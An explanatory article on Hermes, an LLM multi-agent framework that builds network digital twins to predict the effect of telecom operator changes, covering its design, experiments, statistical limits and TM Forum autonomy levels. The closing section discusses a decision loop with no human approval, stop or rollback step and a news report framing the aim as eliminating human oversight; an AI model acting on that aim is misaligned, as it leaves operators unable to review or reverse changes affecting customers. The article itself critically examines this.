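# Merouane Debbah on LLM agents for autonomous networks and the Hermes framework

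## Autonomous networks and Debbah's part in the work

Hermes is an experimental software framework that predicts how a change by the operator will affect a mobile phone network. Six researchers published it in November 2024, including Merouane Debbah, a professor at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi who has worked on wireless communication since 1999. Hermes uses large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as agents. Each agent has a role, often has tools, and carries out steps of a larger task. Some agents plan a computer model of the network, and others write and check its code.

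The wider aim is an autonomous telecommunications network, which configures, repairs and optimises itself with little or no human action. An operator can sensibly let software change a live network without human instruction only if the likely effect of each change is known beforehand. Engineers currently make most of these predictions. Hermes is an attempt to use LLMs instead, so its results are relevant to deciding how much of a network should run without people.

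### What people still do by hand

A mobile network connects to nearby phones by radio through base stations, which are fixed sites on masts or rooftops. Each station serves an area made up of one or more cells, and the settings in one cell affect neighbouring cells. Raising a station's transmit power gives its own users a stronger signal but causes more interference for users of neighbouring stations. Switching a station off saves electricity, but its users then have to connect to nearby stations, which may already be busy.

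Ayed, Maatouk and colleagues (2024) write in *Hermes* that operators rely on specialists to work out such effects. These specialists study many types of network data, characterise how the network behaves and write rules to meet a given goal. This approach works for a limited set of changes, but it requires costly measurement campaigns, and the authors consider it unsustainable for large future networks. General-purpose simulators are the usual alternative, but they often misjudge what real equipment can do and do not describe the operator's particular network.

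The volume of work is the industry's main argument for automation. An operator may run equipment from several vendors across millions of cells and service configurations, and Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes more alarms in a day than a control room can meaningfully read. TM Forum, an industry association with more than 800 member companies, surveyed 125 people at 80 companies and found that cheaper operation and maintenance and automatic fault repair were among their top reasons for automating. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* adds that human error during network changes causes the "overwhelming majority" of outages. It gives no figure, and TM Forum campaigns for automation, but the claim is relevant here because Hermes tries to assess such changes.

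### The levels of autonomy

TM Forum also maintains the scale the industry uses to measure how autonomous its networks are. The scale has six levels, from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully automatic), and divides network operation into five activities: awareness (noticing what is happening), analysis (finding out why), decision (choosing a response), execution (carrying it out) and intent (setting a high-level goal, such as lower energy use). The table follows the taxonomy in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024).

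| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2, partial | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

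At Level 1, the software performs a specific repetitive subtask configured in advance. A Level 2 system can run a closed loop, in which it measures, adjusts and measures again, but only for particular units and under fixed rules. At Level 3, the rules in certain parts of the network can change as conditions change. Level 4 extends this across several parts at once and adds prediction, so the system can act before a fault affects customers.

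The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the contentious one because it moves decisions from people to the system. Under TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management, the system must handle at least 90% of the sub-scenarios automatically, but people still review certain faults that it could repair remotely.

A Level 4 rating also covers only one scenario, meaning one type of operation in one part of the network, so the phrase "Level 4 network" overstates what assessors have rated. NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026 with the equipment maker Ericsson. The scenario was handling atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and applies a fix that it can roll back. Telecoms Tech News notes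 that Ericsson claims no human intervention only "in the standard operational flow", so people still have to handle anything outside it.

### Where operators stand in 2026

The Hermes paper placed the industry in the middle of the scale at the time and cited an aim of reaching Level 3 before 2026. Most operators missed that target. In TM Forum's March 2026 report, summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3.

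Other surveys produced different results, which also differ from one another. *Navigating autonomous networks*, a joint study by the IBM Institute for Business Value and TM Forum using 2025 data, found an average level of 1.9. In that study, 6% of operators reported Level 4 and another 22% reported Level 3, a somewhat larger advanced group than in TM Forum's later survey. Accenture, whose figures Fierce Network also reports, put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1.

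Part of the spread comes from how automation is measured. Companies mostly grade themselves, and TM Forum has concluded that its own evaluation tool is too subjective and too high-level. Executives at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, told Fierce Network (*How automated are operator networks today*, 2026) that many large operators are much less advanced than they claim in public. Blue Planet has an interest in saying this, but its view fits the low survey averages better than the announcements do.

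The announcements are nonetheless multiplying. By June 2026 TM Forum had reported 40 validations for 17 operators, and it awarded more than 35 at its Innovate Asia event in November, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). Asian companies lead, and this was the central message from TM Forum's leaders at the event, as Poulos (2026) reports in *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco*. A validation does not necessarily mean Level 4, however. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* lists validated scores of 3.6 for the Saudi operator STC and 3.8 for AIS of Thailand.

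Bain breaks down 45 operators' self-assessments by type of work, which is more informative than any overall average. Energy efficiency averaged 3.9, while network change management, which covers adjusting equipment and configuration from start to finish, averaged 1.9. If TM Forum is right about the cause of outages, operators have automated least where human error does the most damage. Bain attributes the low score to old support systems, equipment from many vendors and data held in separate departments. Better prediction would remove none of these obstacles, so even a perfect Hermes would solve only part of the problem.

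Not every operator wants to reach the top of the autonomy scale. Roberto Kung, a senior executive at Orange, told IBM's researchers that it makes no sense "to force Level 4 everywhere". The same study found that many parts of networks stay at Level 3 because data gaps or regulatory limits outweigh the return on going further. TM Forum holds that operators cannot reach Level 4 without AI agents, which has made trust in agents a practical question. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy operators can safely grant an agent if they cannot prove what it did or why. Daws (2026), in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, reported that TM Forum urged operators in September 2026 to limit agents' authority and verify their actions.

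### From intent to execution

Ayed and colleagues describe how an autonomous network would act on an instruction, using the example of an operator that wants to cut the network's energy consumption by 2%. That goal is the intent, which specifies a result but not how to achieve it.

A component called the intent translator turns the goal into candidate policies, which are concrete changes that might achieve it, such as activating a shutdown mechanism in certain base stations. It uses a knowledge base of historical data and engineering expertise. It also sets the targets and constraints that any policy must meet, because a network could easily save 2% of its energy by giving customers worse service.

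A network digital twin, a computer model of this particular network, then estimates how each candidate would affect several measures at once, including energy efficiency, latency (the delay before data arrives) and throughput (the amount of data that gets through per second). A decision module ranks the candidates against the targets and constraints and picks the best, and the execution stage applies it to the real network. Finally, the system measures the outcome and adds it to the knowledge base, so the next round starts with better information.

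In TM Forum's terms this is at least a Level 4 loop, because a person may set the goal, but the system analyses, decides and executes. The paper describes no step where a person approves the chosen policy, so the loop depends heavily on the digital twin. If the twin underestimated how far a shutdown would weaken the signal for nearby users, the decision module would rank a harmful policy first, and the feedback would reveal the mistake only after it had affected customers. Ayed and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, writing that the accuracy of the analysis stage determines whether the executed policy achieves the intent.

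Existing digital twins combine expert knowledge, machine learning and network data, but each serves a narrow purpose. Operators care about different measures, and the data they may use varies with the provider and local regulation, so engineers often have to design a new twin for a new question. That is too slow for a loop that is supposed to handle any intent. Hermes addresses this by having LLM agents build a suitable twin for each candidate policy.

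### Debbah and the "telecommunications brain"

Debbah worked on the mathematics of radio before he worked on language models. In his doctorate, which he completed in 2002 at what is now the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay, he applied free probability to network design. Free probability is a form of probability theory for quantities, such as matrices, whose order of multiplication matters. As a professor at the French engineering school CentraleSupélec from 2007, he worked on small cells (low-power base stations that each cover a small area) and massive MIMO (the use of a very large number of antennas at a base station). He also worked on algorithms for self-organising networks, so he was studying automation well before LLMs.

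In 2014 Debbah joined Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, as a vice-president of research and development in France, and founded its mathematics laboratory in Boulogne-Billancourt, just outside Paris. In 2021 he moved to the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, where he built up a research centre that developed NOOR, an Arabic language model, and Falcon, a family of openly available LLMs. Since 2023 he has been at Khalifa University, where he founded a research centre for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The centre's work includes TelecomGPT, an LLM adapted to telecommunications.

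Hermes belongs to this last period, and its ambition comes from researchers' earlier idea of a "telecommunications brain", a large-scale intelligence that would understand cause and effect throughout a network, predict its behaviour and adapt it continuously. The Hermes paper cites *Large Generative AI Models for Telecom*, by Bariah and colleagues, for the hope that LLMs could lead to such a system. It also cites *Large Language Models for Telecom* for the difficulties, including handling numbers and knowing the details of telecommunications standards, both of which are important for modelling a network. Ali Maatouk, the first author of that paper, is also the second author of Hermes.

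By late 2024, LLMs had achieved more modest results in the field. Engineers used them to look up passages in technical standards, answer questions about specifications and turn commands, such as setting a base station's power to a given value, into configuration files. Ayed and colleagues regard these uses mostly as aids to human staff that rely on the models' skill with language. As a harder test, they propose that an LLM comes closer to being a telecommunications brain if it can understand how a network's components and settings affect its performance well enough to build a working model of the whole network. This is a reasonable first test, though a narrow one, because a system could pass it and still be unfit to decide which changes to make.

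Six people produced the test and the claims that rest on it. Fadhel Ayed is the first author. He, Maatouk, Nicola Piovesan and Antonio De Domenico all list Huawei's Paris Research Center as an affiliation, and Maatouk also lists Yale University. Debbah is fifth, under Khalifa University, and Zhi-Quan Luo of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is last. Four of the six therefore worked for a company that sells equipment to the operators in question. The paper does not record who contributed what, and its conclusions should not be attributed to Debbah personally in the way that his public remarks about networks without human intervention can be.

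## How Hermes builds a model of a network

Ayed and colleagues say a telecommunications brain must be able to model cause and effect in a network, across tasks of increasing difficulty. Adjusting a setting is the simplest. A station that packs data more densely into its signal sends more per second but causes more errors, so choosing the setting requires predicting where the errors become unacceptable. Recommending a policy, such as shutting down a station, is harder because it also changes how users move between cells and how the remaining stations share out their capacity. Planning a new site is harder still, because it requires predicting the effect of equipment that nobody has installed yet.

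GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in the main experiments, usually failed at such tasks on its own. The researchers describe five weaknesses in the LLMs of 2024, and the design of Hermes at least partly addresses each one.

| Weakness in 2024 models | Example | Answer in Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Misjudging which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger | LLMs reason and write code, and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic |
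| Telecom knowledge | Gaps in the details of technical standards, especially in small models | Agents can draw on a repository of expert-designed models |
| Planning | Concentrating on one step and losing sight of the whole task or its constraints | Agents begin with a rough outline and add detail in stages |
| Turning concepts into correct execution | Knowing the formula for signal quality but entering values in the wrong unit | The plan lists inputs and outputs for every step, and test runs compare results with known values |
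| Hallucination (plausible but false output) | Inventing a fact and failing to recognise it as false | Separate agents criticise each proposal, and test runs provide numerical feedback |

Ayed and colleagues explain how Hermes addresses LLMs' problems with computation, planning and hallucination. Its answers to the other two problems are inferred from how the system works, and its answer to the lack of telecom knowledge is the weakest. Hermes has no agent that looks up standards documents, so unless an expert has supplied a model, the formulas come from whatever the LLM learned in training. Some researchers have proposed training LLMs directly on radio signals and network measurements instead. The Hermes team saw large obstacles to this, partly because operators and equipment makers often keep such data private.

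### How far the weaknesses have lasted

The table covers models from the GPT-4o era, and parts of it soon became outdated. *TeleMath* (Colle, Sana and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 500 telecom problems with numerical answers. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, solved about 70% in a single attempt, while Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model more than twice as large, solved 36%. Four of the six Hermes authors worked on that study. Debbah also co-wrote *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which lists a score of 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same benchmark.

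Gaps in specialist knowledge have lasted longer. Wang and colleagues asked strong models, including GPT-5.4, to explain which standards group is responsible for a given technical topic. Even when given detailed instructions and the correct answer, the models produced a valid explanation for only about half of the questions. LLMs also did poorly in 2025 when GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, tested whether they could turn a plain-language request into a valid configuration file. The top models scored under 30, according to Powell's *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*. Writing configuration files is a different skill from modelling a network, and stronger models have appeared since both tests.

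A later experiment supports Hermes's decision to leave arithmetic to ordinary software. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, describe a newer system for building network twins that also has a planner, a modeller and a coder. An external program runs the resulting scripts. They gave four LLMs a text description of a randomly generated network and asked for the immediate neighbours of one node, which a few lines of code would find exactly every time. Three of the LLMs did well on small networks but scored close to zero at 100 nodes. The four included small models such as GPT 5.4 mini, so the result is weak evidence about the best LLMs.

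### Designing the blueprint

Hermes divides the work between a Designer, which plans the model, and a Coder, which turns the plan into a Python program. Each consists of several LLM agents with separate instructions. The Designer starts with one candidate policy, such as lowering a station's transmit power, and a description of the available data.

Agents called coarse-grained generators first write general ideas about the task, without equations. For a power change, one might note that the wanted signal will weaken, that interference elsewhere will change and that the model should end by calculating each user's signal quality. Each generator passes its ideas to an evaluator, an agent that looks for problems and proposes solutions. It might point out that the plan needs data the operator does not have. The evaluator's prompt uses a method called Foresee and Reflect, in which the LLM anticipates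 difficulties and then reconsiders the proposal.

Fine-grained generators then combine the ideas that survived. The paper compares this to a genetic algorithm, an optimisation method that mixes parts of good solutions to produce better ones. Each generator adds the mathematics and produces a full strategy with formulas or pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). A blueprint editor merges the strategies into a single plan, and a blueprint refiner looks for missing terms, checks the equations and considers whether the quantities are a sensible size. The paper does not specify how many generators Hermes uses or what a run costs.

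The finished blueprint is a YAML file, a text format that both people and programs can read. It gives the name, inputs, outputs and logic of every step. The paper's example for a change in transmit power has four steps:

1. Update the transmit power and the signal strength that each user receives.
2. Estimate the interference from other cells.
3. Calculate the noise from the bandwidth.
4. Recompute the signal quality.

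Several independent drafts should reduce the risk that one careless omission spoils the plan. In the main experiments, however, every agent ran on GPT-4o, so a gap in that model's knowledge could affect the generators, evaluators and refiner alike. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a similar case from another field. An LLM agent writing a simulation of material building up on a surface left out the term that slows the build-up as the surface fills, although it had repeatedly discussed that effect. When the researchers challenged it to check its equations, it produced "more sophisticated wrong arguments, not corrections". This was one episode with one agent, and Hermes does use a separate agent for criticism, but it is a reason not to rely on the refiner alone.

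### Writing and running the code

Ayed and colleagues consider direct translation from blueprint to program inherently unreliable, so the coding phase also has several stages. A code generator writes a first version in Python. A code refiner then checks it against a list of mistakes Hermes has often made, such as using the wrong scale for a quantity, mixing up the order of data columns or failing to load a file.

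The code interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than an LLM, then runs the program. If the program crashes, the interpreter sends the error message to a debugger agent, which edits the code and tries again. If the program still fails after several attempts, Hermes discards the work and restarts from the design phase. Restarting makes sense when the plan is unworkable, but it also discards a good plan that was badly coded.

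A program that runs can still be wrong. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) planted 45 defects in correct factory models and tested whether each model would still build and run. This test rejected only four of the defective models. Wrong capacities, routes and units all passed, because the software could not compare the model with what the user intended. Hermes therefore also needs to check that the numbers are right.

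### Checking the blocks against known values

By the third phase, each step of the blueprint is a block with its own code, and Hermes treats two types of block differently. An operation block changes the modelled network, such as by turning off a cell or altering a parameter. A functional block uses its inputs to calculate a value, such as a user's signal quality or the cell a phone will connect to.

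Functional blocks can run separately from the rest of the model. The interpreter runs each one on sample inputs from the operator's data and compares its output with the known correct value, where one exists. The results go back to the Designer. If the two values differ, the Designer revises the blueprint and the Coder updates the program to match. Ayed and colleagues designed this phase to find unit mistakes and faulty equations. Unlike the earlier reviews, it does not depend on an LLM to detect errors.

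### A worked example

The power-control task shows what the check can do. The signal values here are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Hermes has to predict the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which is the strength of the wanted signal divided by interference plus noise:

SINR = S / (I + N)

The formula requires power in ordinary units, such as milliwatts. Radio engineers usually record power in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which 0 dBm is one milliwatt and each drop of 10 divides the power by ten. A program must therefore convert the values first.

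Suppose a phone receives its station's signal at −80 dBm, with interference at −90 dBm and noise at −100 dBm. In milliwatts these are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰, so the SINR is 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹⁰), or about 9.1. Engineers often express the ratio in decibels, as 10 × log₁₀(9.1), which gives 9.6 dB. If the operator cuts the station's power by 3 dB, or roughly half, the wanted signal falls to −83 dBm. The interference comes from other stations and does not change, so the SINR falls to about 4.6, or 6.6 dB.

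Ayed and colleagues warn that an LLM may have learned this formula and still put the dBm values straight into it, which gives −80 / (−90 − 100) = 0.42.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted signal | −80 dBm | −83 dBm |
| Interference | −90 dBm | −90 dBm |
| Noise | −100 dBm | −100 dBm |
| Correct SINR | 9.1 (9.6 dB) | 4.6 (6.6 dB) |
| Result with unconverted dBm values | 0.42 | 0.44 |

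Python runs the faulty calculation without an error, so the debugger has nothing to fix. The result, 0.42, is also a believable SINR for a phone with poor reception. But the mistake reverses the predicted effect of the policy. The predicted SINR rises slightly when the signal weakens, so the decision module could classify a harmful cut as an improvement.

The feedback check would catch the error if the data included the correct SINR for this phone before the cut. The interpreter would run the SINR block, get 0.42 and compare it with the correct value, 9.1. This result, about 95% too low, would go back to the Designer, which could then add the missing conversion.

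Checking blocks separately can also reveal mistakes that barely change the final answer. The paper's example blueprint calculates noise as follows:

noise in dBm = −174 + 10 × log₁₀(bandwidth in hertz)

Thermal noise in one hertz of bandwidth at room temperature is −174 dBm. A bandwidth of 25 megahertz gives about −100 dBm, as in the example above. The operator's configuration data list bandwidth in megahertz, so the script must first multiply it by a million. Without that step, the noise would come out at −160 dBm, a million times too weak, but the SINR would rise only from 9.1 to 10 because interference affects this phone more than noise does. A test of the final figure might miss the error, but testing the noise block against a correct value, if one were available, would catch it. The bug would matter far more for a phone with little interference, where noise largely determines reception.

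### What an engineer can inspect

Hermes delivers its estimate with the blueprint and the code, so an engineer can examine the reasoning without working through the whole program. In the paper's example, the noise step comes with its formula, its script and a short explanation, so a specialist could question it. The formula covers only thermal noise and omits noise from the receiver's own electronics, for which Colle and colleagues allow 5 dB in an expert-written sample problem. The specialist might also ask whether signal and noise cover the same bandwidth, because the standard measure of received signal strength covers one narrow slice of the radio channel, while this formula adds up noise over whatever bandwidth the configuration lists.

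*Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) argues for a readable specification of this kind in simulation work generally, because people can then find mistakes in the plan separately from mistakes in the code. It also warns that a specification can follow the required format and still misrepresent the system. A blueprint makes errors easier to find only if someone with the right knowledge reads it, which the Hermes process does not require.

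### What the check cannot catch

The feedback check tests only the blocks in the blueprint, so it can miss an omitted step. Suppose the policy is to switch off a base station, and the blueprint estimates the saving by subtracting that station's energy use from the network's total. The neighbouring stations that take on its users will use more energy. If the blueprint leaves this out, every functional block can match its known values while the model as a whole overestimates the saving. Hermes also does not compare operation blocks with known values, so an agent or an engineer would have to notice if one switched off the wrong cell.

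*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) describes a stricter method for checking some physics simulations. Ordinary software works out which equations the generated code solves and compares them, term by term, with the equations the user specified, so detecting a missing term does not depend on an LLM noticing it. The method requires a simulation package whose components each have a fixed mathematical meaning, and a full set of equations to compare against. Hermes starts with a description of a task and has no independent list of what a complete model should contain.

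The check also needs known values, which are scarcest for the changes an operator most needs to predict. Data from existing stations can confirm a SINR formula, but nobody can measure how phones will connect to a station that has not been built. The experiments avoided this problem by using a simulator to provide the correct answers.

A test of physical plausibility could help where no answer is available. *ComAgent* (2026), a later multi-agent system for wireless networks, includes a scoring agent that checks whether results obey wireless constraints and make physical sense. Such a test should reject the reversed result in the power-control example, since weakening a phone's own signal cannot improve its reception if nothing else changes. It would be much less useful for catching a forecast that got the direction right but was off by a third.

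## What the Hermes experiments showed and what people still had to supply

Ayed and colleagues counted a run of Hermes as successful if its estimates fell within 10% of the correct values, so a forecast that was off by a third would have failed. The correct values came from a numerical simulator of a small network with 10 base stations, each serving three sectors. The researchers set four tasks, which differ in how many blocks a working model needs:

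- Power control (at least four blocks): predict each user's SINR as transmit power changes.
- Energy saving (at least five): predict the network's total energy use after one station shuts down.
- Energy saving and signal quality (at least six): predict how the same shutdown affects users' SINR as well as energy use.
- New base station (at least seven): predict every user's SINR after the operator adds a station.

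The researchers ran Hermes 20 times on each task, with GPT-4o behind every agent. They compared it with two simpler methods. In one, GPT-4o reasoned through the problem step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought, and then wrote the code itself. In the other, Hermes's Coder turned that chain-of-thought solution into a program, without a Designer. They also repeated two of the tasks with two sizes of Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta. The table gives the success rates.

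| LLM and task | Chain-of-thought | Hermes without the Designer | Full Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, power control | 35% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, new base station | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, average of power control and energy saving | 25% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405b, same average | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-70b, same average | 0% | 5% | 25% |

Hermes did best in every row, and its lead over chain-of-thought grew from 50 percentage points on the easiest task to 70 on the hardest. If the GPT-4o average includes the power-control runs in the first row, Hermes succeeded on energy saving alone 80% of the time, compared with 15% for chain-of-thought.

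### How much 20 runs can show

Success rates from twenty runs have a wide margin of error. Hermes's 85% on power control has a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind a small sample, of 64% to 95%. Its 75% on the new base station has an interval of 53% to 89%. Chain-of-thought succeeded only once on the new station, which gives an interval of 1% to 24%. Hermes is therefore clearly better than chain-of-thought on this task, the hardest one. Hermes's drop from 85% to 75% is a difference of two runs, which chance could easily explain.

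The evidence for the Designer also comes mainly from the harder task, the new station. On power control, Hermes succeeded 17 times with the Designer and 13 times without it. If both versions were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 27% of the time. For the new station, Hermes succeeded 15 times with the Designer and 5 times without it, and the corresponding probability is 0.4%.

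It is less clear which part of the Designer's work helped. Removing the Designer also removes the chance to correct a plan after a failed feedback check, and Ayed and colleagues did not test a version that planned the same way without feedback. Full Hermes also uses more LLM calls than a single chain-of-thought attempt, so some of its advantage could come from the extra attempts. A later benchmark gives some reason to doubt that extra attempts explain much. In *WirelessBench*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer wireless problems five times and combined the answers, which raised its average score by only 1.5 points, to 69.5%.

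Repeating one task 20 times shows how often Hermes gets that task right, but little about how it would handle a fifth kind of change, such as tilting an antenna. Operators need a system that can handle untested changes. The researchers also chose the tasks and wrote the prompts, including the list of common coding mistakes that the Coder checks for. If they compiled that list while working on these four tasks, the scores probably overstate how well Hermes would do on new ones.

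### What a success meant

Starting with a simulator is sensible because it avoids testing an unproven system on paying customers. But agreement with a simulator mainly shows that Hermes can reconstruct the kind of formulas the simulator's programmers used. Ayed and colleagues criticise general-purpose simulators for modelling real equipment inaccurately, and their own test has the same weakness. The test also covers only 30 sectors.

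The Hermes paper does not specify whether the known values used in the feedback phase were separate from those used for scoring. This matters most for the new base station. If the feedback included SINR values from after the station was added, Hermes had been given part of the answer. With only earlier values, the test was fair and closer to what an operator could do in practice.

The 10% limit is also loose for some decisions. An estimate could be off by several times the 2% energy cut in the researchers' example and still count as a success. The definition doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the network's total energy use or to the change in it. Suppose ten identical stations each use one unit of energy. One shuts down, and its neighbours use 0.2 more units in total to serve its users, so the network now uses 9.2 units. A model that left out the shutdown would predict 10, which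 is 8.7% too high and would pass if the limit applies to total use.

Hermes writes a separate model for each candidate policy, so the models' errors may differ and could distort the decision module's ranking. An error that affected every candidate equally would cancel out.

The experiments covered only this evaluation stage. Hermes received each policy ready-made, and the researchers did not test the intent translator, the decision module or execution. Failures would also accumulate in the full loop, because the decision module has to compare several candidates. With five candidates and independent errors, all five estimates would be within 10% in only 24% of rounds at a 75% success rate, and in 44% at an 85% success rate. Some, but not all, of the bad estimates would change the ranking.

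The abstract describes the modelling as "automatic, reliable, and accurate". "Automatic" is fair for the GPT-4o runs, once people had set up the task. "Reliable" is hard to defend because Hermes failed in one run out of every four to seven, especially as an operator would not know which runs had failed. Running Hermes three times and keeping the result that two runs agree on might help. If each run succeeded 75% of the time and failures were independent, at least two of the three would be right 84% of the time. The failures may well not be independent, since every run uses the same LLM and prompts, and Ayed and colleagues do not analyse why some GPT-4o runs failed.

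### Expert-designed blocks

The Llama results were much worse, and Ayed and colleagues give three reasons. They had written the prompts for GPT-4o, open models were weaker at planning and reasoning, and the Llama models tended to produce oversimplified network models and poorer code. Because the prompts were not written for Llama, 45% and 25% probably understate what the Llama models could do, and someone may have to rewrite the prompts to use a different LLM in Hermes.

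The researchers then gave the Llama models a repository of expert-designed blocks, each a ready-made model of one part of the network. The success rates are again averages for power control and energy saving.

| Expert-designed blocks available | Llama-3.1-70b | Llama-3.1-405b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% |
| One | 25% | 50% |
| Two | 30% | 65% |
| Three | 45% | 70% |
| Four | 60% | 75% |
| Five | 75% | 80% |

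With five blocks, the smaller model tripled its success rate and came close to GPT-4o's rate with no blocks. The overall rise is convincing for both models, but the individual steps are less convincing because a five-point difference is only two runs if each figure covers 20 runs of each task.

Power control needs at least four blocks and energy saving at least five, so a repository of five could contain most of the model for either task, leaving the LLM to choose the right blocks and connect them. Ayed and colleagues do not specify which blocks they added at each step, so it is hard to know how much modelling the LLM still had to do. Even with this help, Llama-3.1-70b failed a quarter of the time. The researchers did not test the blocks with GPT-4o or on the two harder tasks, so it is unknown whether expert help would prevent the failures that matter most.

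This result supports a more modest role for LLMs than that of a telecommunications brain. Engineers would write and test the blocks, and the LLM would assemble them for each new question. That could still save a lot of work, because one good SINR block would serve three of the four tasks tested. The saving depends on how many blocks a real operator would need and how often equipment changes would make them obsolete, and the experiments measured neither.

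Ayed and colleagues acknowledge "the critical role of human-designed models" and recommend building a well-organised library of them, including existing simulators and data-driven twins. They also suggest storing successful blueprints for Hermes to reuse. This might reduce the need for experts over time, but someone must first verify that a blueprint works. The experiments used a simulator for this. A real network would require measurements, which the researchers expect could reach terabytes per hour for a single city.

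### Evidence since 2024

As of December 2026, the Hermes paper does not appear to have a journal version, and no one appears to have repeated its experiments independently or retested the framework with a newer LLM. The preprint has only one version, dated 10 November 2024, and Ayed and colleagues still cite it on their project page. The page also lists a seventh author, Mohamed Sana of Huawei, who is not named on the paper.

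Results from newer systems are not directly comparable either. Hou and colleagues report over 90% accuracy for the digital twins that Janus builds, in networks of up to 200 nodes. Janus fills in missing information about the network's current state, then uses the twin to make decisions, such as which station each user should connect to. The accuracy figure does not measure the share of runs that correctly forecast a change, so it cannot show that Janus is better than Hermes.

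Stronger LLMs would probably raise Hermes's scores, since the design improved so much when Llama was replaced with GPT-4o. On the TeleMath calculation problems, Wang and colleagues list 75% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 73% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both close to GPT-5's 79%. These figures depend heavily on test conditions. Wang's team lists 45% for Llama-3.3-70B, nine points more than Colle and colleagues found, but only 30% for Qwen3.5-27B, although the older Qwen3-32B solved about 70% in Colle's test. A limit on answer length may explain part of the gap between the Qwen results.

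WirelessBench is more useful for understanding why LLMs get wireless calculations wrong. It contains 3,392 problems, ranging from textbook exercises to deciding how much bandwidth a moving user will need. Tong and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and Qwen-Turbo, so their results say nothing about the newest models, but GPT-4o is also the model behind Hermes's best scores. It averaged 68% without tools. The researchers sorted its mistakes into four groups:

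| Type of mistake | Share of GPT-4o's errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula, or wrong values put into it | 31% |
| Correct steps joined up wrongly | 28% |
| Wrong unit or order of magnitude | 23% |
| Arithmetic | 18% |

If GPT-4o makes similar mistakes inside Hermes, the Python interpreter should remove most of the arithmetic errors, and the feedback check should catch many of the unit errors. Arithmetic and unit errors make up about two-fifths of the total. The rest are mistakes in choosing formulas and connecting steps, tasks that Hermes leaves to the Designer or to expert-designed blocks.

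A system with a calculator, a unit converter and other wireless tools averaged 84.6%, and unit errors almost disappeared. Some of that gain came from the tools' ability to look up the quality of the radio channel at a user's location, which GPT-4o alone had to guess. Tong and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark, and they warn that this may have helped its score. AFlow, a method that other researchers developed for designing agent workflows automatically, reached 73.3%.

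Agents with much newer models still struggle with real network faults. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 234 troubleshooting tasks built from recorded outputs of equipment from several vendors. Nicola Piovesan and Antonio De Domenico, who co-wrote the Hermes paper, worked on the benchmark, as did Sana. (One of the agents tested, HermesAgent, is an unrelated product from Nous Research.) The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, correctly reconstructed the route that traffic took through the network in 88% of cases but fully identified the cause of a fault in only 48%.

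That agent also carried out only about half of the checks experts had marked as necessary. The measure is strict, because it accepts only the exact commands on the experts' route, but Yan and colleagues found that agents often reached a correct answer without the evidence an engineer would want before acting on it. This problem cannot be seen in Hermes's success rate, because an estimate within 10% counts as a success even if two mistakes in the blueprint cancelled out.

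### Human intervention and human oversight

Ayed and colleagues treat human work mainly as an obstacle. In their abstract, they attribute the lack of full autonomy to "reliance on human intervention for modeling network behaviors and defining policies". They also write that current LLMs are far from taking control of networks. Their experiments support this, since people supplied the policies, the prompts, the reference values and, for the weaker models, much of the network model itself.

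Intervention in this sense means the work an engineer does in studying data and writing formulas, while human oversight is people's ability to review, approve, stop or reverse what an automated system does. An operator could automate all of the modelling and still require an engineer's approval before switching off a station. The paper does not argue against such a requirement, but its loop has no approval step, no way to stop a change in progress and no rollback to the previous settings.

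Middle East AI News presented a plan to automate engineers' modelling work as a plan to remove their control. Its article *Hermes 'telecom brain' advances autonomous mobile networks* reported that the framework advances research towards "the goal of eliminating human oversight in telecom operations". That reading is understandable, because Ayed and colleagues aim for "fully autonomous network operations". Middle East AI News also reported that Hermes can adapt on its own to faults and changes in network load, which the experiments did not test. The 82.5% success rate it gave for "diverse network tasks" is the average for power control and energy saving only.

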